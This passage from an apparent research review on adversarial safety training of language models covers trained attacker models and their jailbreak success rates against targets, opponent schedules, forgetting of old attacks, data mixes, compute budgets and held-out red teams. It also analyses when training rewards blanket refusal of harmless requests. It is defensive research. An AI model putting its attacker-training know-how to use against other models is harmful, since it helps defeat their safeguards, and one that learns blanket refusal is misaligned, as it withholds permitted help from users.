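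Removing a model's refusals is not enough to make it a strong attacker. Against GPT-4.1, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed succeeded on 14% of held-out harmful requests with a single message. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to attack, which raised its success rate from about 16% to 72.5%, and to 90% when it could send up to five messages. They also found that attackers trained against a relatively strong target did better against unfamiliar models. GPT-Red's developers trained it against several defenders at once to keep its attacks varied.

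Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested opponent schedules more directly in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, a study of cooperation between models. They had pairs of language models answer the same problem while other models scored the answers, then trained all the models to prefer the better answers. Each model had a rating based on its past results. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems for different ways of choosing the opponent.

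| Rating gap between opponents | Accuracy | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Grows during training | 87.8% | 2 |
| Always as small as possible | 87.5% | 2 |
| Shrinks during training | 86.5% | 8 |
| Always as large as possible | 86.1% | 2 |
| Single-model baseline | 85.7% | none |

Hahn and colleagues conclude that models benefit from gradually harder opponents and that constant exposure to very hard ones works worst. The evidence for this is weak. The best and worst schedules differ by about 16 problems out of 956, and each result has a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points. One schedule also ran for four times as many rounds as the others. A large rating gap can mean either a much stronger or a much weaker opponent, and for the top-rated model it always means a weaker one. The models were also trying to solve problems, not to make each other fail, so the result provides little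 evidence about safety training.

The same study compares ways of choosing tasks more cleanly. Its system trained more on problems on which the models still disagreed, while an earlier method chose problems at random. With the same training method for both, choosing by disagreement rather than at random changed average scores across 12 benchmarks by +2.4, +0.7 and −0.3 points in three groups of models. Hahn and colleagues emphasise larger gains, of up to 7.4%, but these come from changing the training method as well.

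### Keeping old attacks and adding new ones

A defender that trains only on the latest attacks may forget how to resist earlier ones. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated wind farm with two turbines. The front turbine slows the wind reaching the one behind it, and the defender is a controller that turns the turbines to reduce this effect. The attacker falsifies sensor readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power, within fixed limits.

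Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training an attacker and a controller. In an arms race, each new controller trained only against the latest attacker. With a pool, it trained against a random choice from all earlier attackers and ordinary sensor noise. In self-play, the attacker and controller learned at the same time. They then tested the best controller from each method, plus one trained only on sensor noise, against the strongest attackers from the three methods.

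The arms-race controller did best. In their worst pairings, it produced 7.9% more power than a simple strategy that leaves the turbines facing the wind, while the noise-trained controller lost 39%. Most of the attackers in this test came from other methods, so what the arms-race controller learned carried over to unfamiliar attackers.

But arms-race training caused the most obvious forgetting. One controller lost the ability to handle ordinary sensor noise, and another lost the ability to work with accurate readings. Pool training gave the best results under both conditions in nearly every round, but after the eighth round its controller also lost the ability to use accurate readings. The pool apparently contained no accurate readings, and each member's share of training shrank as the pool grew, which may explain the late failure. Forgetting also affected the attackers, as later ones from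 the arms race and the pool did less damage to an expert-designed controller than the first ones had.

These results don't establish that an arms race is the best method. Quick and colleagues warn that a different random seed would almost certainly change the results. They also picked each method's best controller after seeing how every version performed, and didn't train a new attacker against any finished controller. The forgetting is the more useful finding because it shows that a defender's last version may not be its best. Developers should save versions throughout training and test each on old attacks and ordinary tasks.

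Keeping every old attack with equal probability has its own problem. If a collection contains 9,900 variants of one trick and 100 of another, the second gets only 1% of the training. Hahn and colleagues use a sampling rule that could help, with wₖ as the current weight of task k and K as the number of tasks:

$$p_k=(1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\gamma}{K}$$

The first part favours tasks that have recently been informative, and the second guarantees each task a minimum share. With γ = 0.2, a fifth of the training is spread evenly across tasks. For adversarial training, it would make sense to treat each type of attack as one task, so that a type with few examples still gets the minimum share. This is an inference, since that study did not test the idea with attacks.

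The evidence for adding new types of attack is stronger, because researchers have tested this on language models. Hu and colleagues' combined training is the clearest example. Fu and colleagues' tests with PAIR suggest that adding more variants of a familiar attack is a poor substitute for adding a missing type.

### How much ordinary data to include

Including ordinary tasks in the training mix protects the defender's usefulness. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which studies how to select adversarial examples for retraining, compared mixes with different shares of the original data, starting from none. A moderate share improved performance substantially, limiting forgetting while keeping the benefit of the adversarial examples.

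In Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, every batch of defender training combines harmful goals with harmless requests. The defender earns a reward for resisting the first and for answering the second helpfully. A rough calculation shows how the mix affects the temptation to refuse everything. Let α be the share of attacks in the training data and p their current success rate, and suppose that resisting an attack and answering a harmless request each earn 1. A defender that refuses everything earns α on average. One that keeps behaving as it does now, and answers all the harmless requests, earns

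$$\alpha(1-p)+(1-\alpha)=1-\alpha p$$

Refusing everything therefore pays better when

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{1+p}$$

If attacks succeed 80% of the time, blanket refusal is the better choice when attacks make up more than 56% of the data. If they succeed 10% of the time, the threshold is 91%. This suggests using more ordinary data at the start, when most attacks still work, and less later. A defender that can tell attacks from ordinary requests earns still more, so the calculation only shows when training could favor blanket refusal as a shortcut. The calculation is also an inference, and its exact thresholds would not apply to GRPO, which compares rewards within each task.

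The kind of harmless training data may matter more than the amount. Bullwinkel and colleagues used plain harmless requests, and the defender remained very helpful on held-out harmless requests throughout training. But the version trained against the larger attacker became too cautious with requests that only looked suspicious. Self-RedTeam includes disguised harmless requests, which give the defender practice at distinguishing suspicious-looking requests from real attacks. For agents, the equivalent would be legitimate instructions inside emails and web pages, so that the defender doesn't learn to ignore everything it reads there.

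No single mix of training attacks is correct in general. Developers can train a few versions of a model with different mixes and compare their attack success rates at a similar rate of unnecessary refusals. Otherwise, a version that refuses more requests, including harmless ones, will look more robust.

### Dividing the compute

Developers have to divide their compute between searching for attacks and training the defender on them. The best division changes during training, because successful attacks become harder to find. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the attacker needs 1/q attempts on average for one success. Suppose training on a successful attack takes as much compute as ten attempts. When half the attempts succeed, the search takes two attempts per success and uses 17% of the compute. When 2% succeed, it takes 50 attempts and uses 83%. In the nine rounds of Go training,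 the attackers used about 18 times as much compute as the defender.

A fixed split chosen at the start will therefore be wrong for much of the training. Developers should instead adjust the split according to how the defender responds to attacks it has already seen. If it learns to resist them within a few updates but the next search finds more, developers should put more of the budget into the search or into new types of attack. If it still fails on attacks it has trained on repeatedly, more searching won't help much, and the training needs to change, as it did when Chen and colleagues replaced the loss. This rule is an inference from the arithmetic and the Go results, and no experiment described here has compared different splits of one budget on a language model.

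Developers also have to choose between many weak attacks and fewer strong ones. A budget of 24,000 attempts could cover 2,400 tasks with 10 attempts each, or 100 tasks with 240 each. Early in training, covering more tasks is probably better, since ten attempts will often be enough and the extra tasks add variety. Once ten attempts almost never succeed, most of them are wasted, and the language-model results of Chen and colleagues and of Howe and colleagues support using fewer, stronger attacks.

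Two techniques can reduce the computation needed to search for attacks. One is to stop each search once it succeeds, as friendly adversarial training does for images. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly end a conversation as soon as the judge's score for the attack passes 0.9. The other is to save strong attacks found on one model and train other defenders on them, as Chen and colleagues did. Saved attacks become less useful as the defender learns to resist them, so they are better suited to the early part of training than to the end.

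### Attackers kept out of training

Some of the budget should go to attackers that never take part in training. Without them, developers can't distinguish general robustness from resistance to their own red team. The difference can be large. In research on images, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, a new set of attacks that was not tailored to each defence. It found lower accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one of 49 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8.

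A held-out attacker also becomes a less reliable test if developers use it to choose between versions of the defender. Suppose they save 20 versions, each of which truly fails on 30% of attacks, and test each on 50 cases. Chance alone will make the best version appear to fail on only about 18%. Developers need one attacker for choosing the version and another, with fresh test cases, for the final measurement.

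The final attacker should start training only after the developers have frozen the defender. An attacker trained earlier can't look for weaknesses that appeared later, such as trusting some new kind of message. Chen and colleagues have used this method on language models, and so have Nasr and colleagues, but neither study establishes how much compute such a test needs. The Go results suggest it may need a lot.

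It also makes sense to vary the new attackers' starting points. An attacker that continues from a training attacker needs less training and tests whether a familiar method still works with more effort. One that starts from a different model, or an earlier version, is more likely to find a new method. Developers should set the budgets before they see any results, or they may be tempted to stop as soon as the success rate looks low.

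If the new attacker succeeds, developers will want to train the defender on its attacks. Once they do, that attacker is part of the red team, and they need to train another one to test whether the improved defender is robust.
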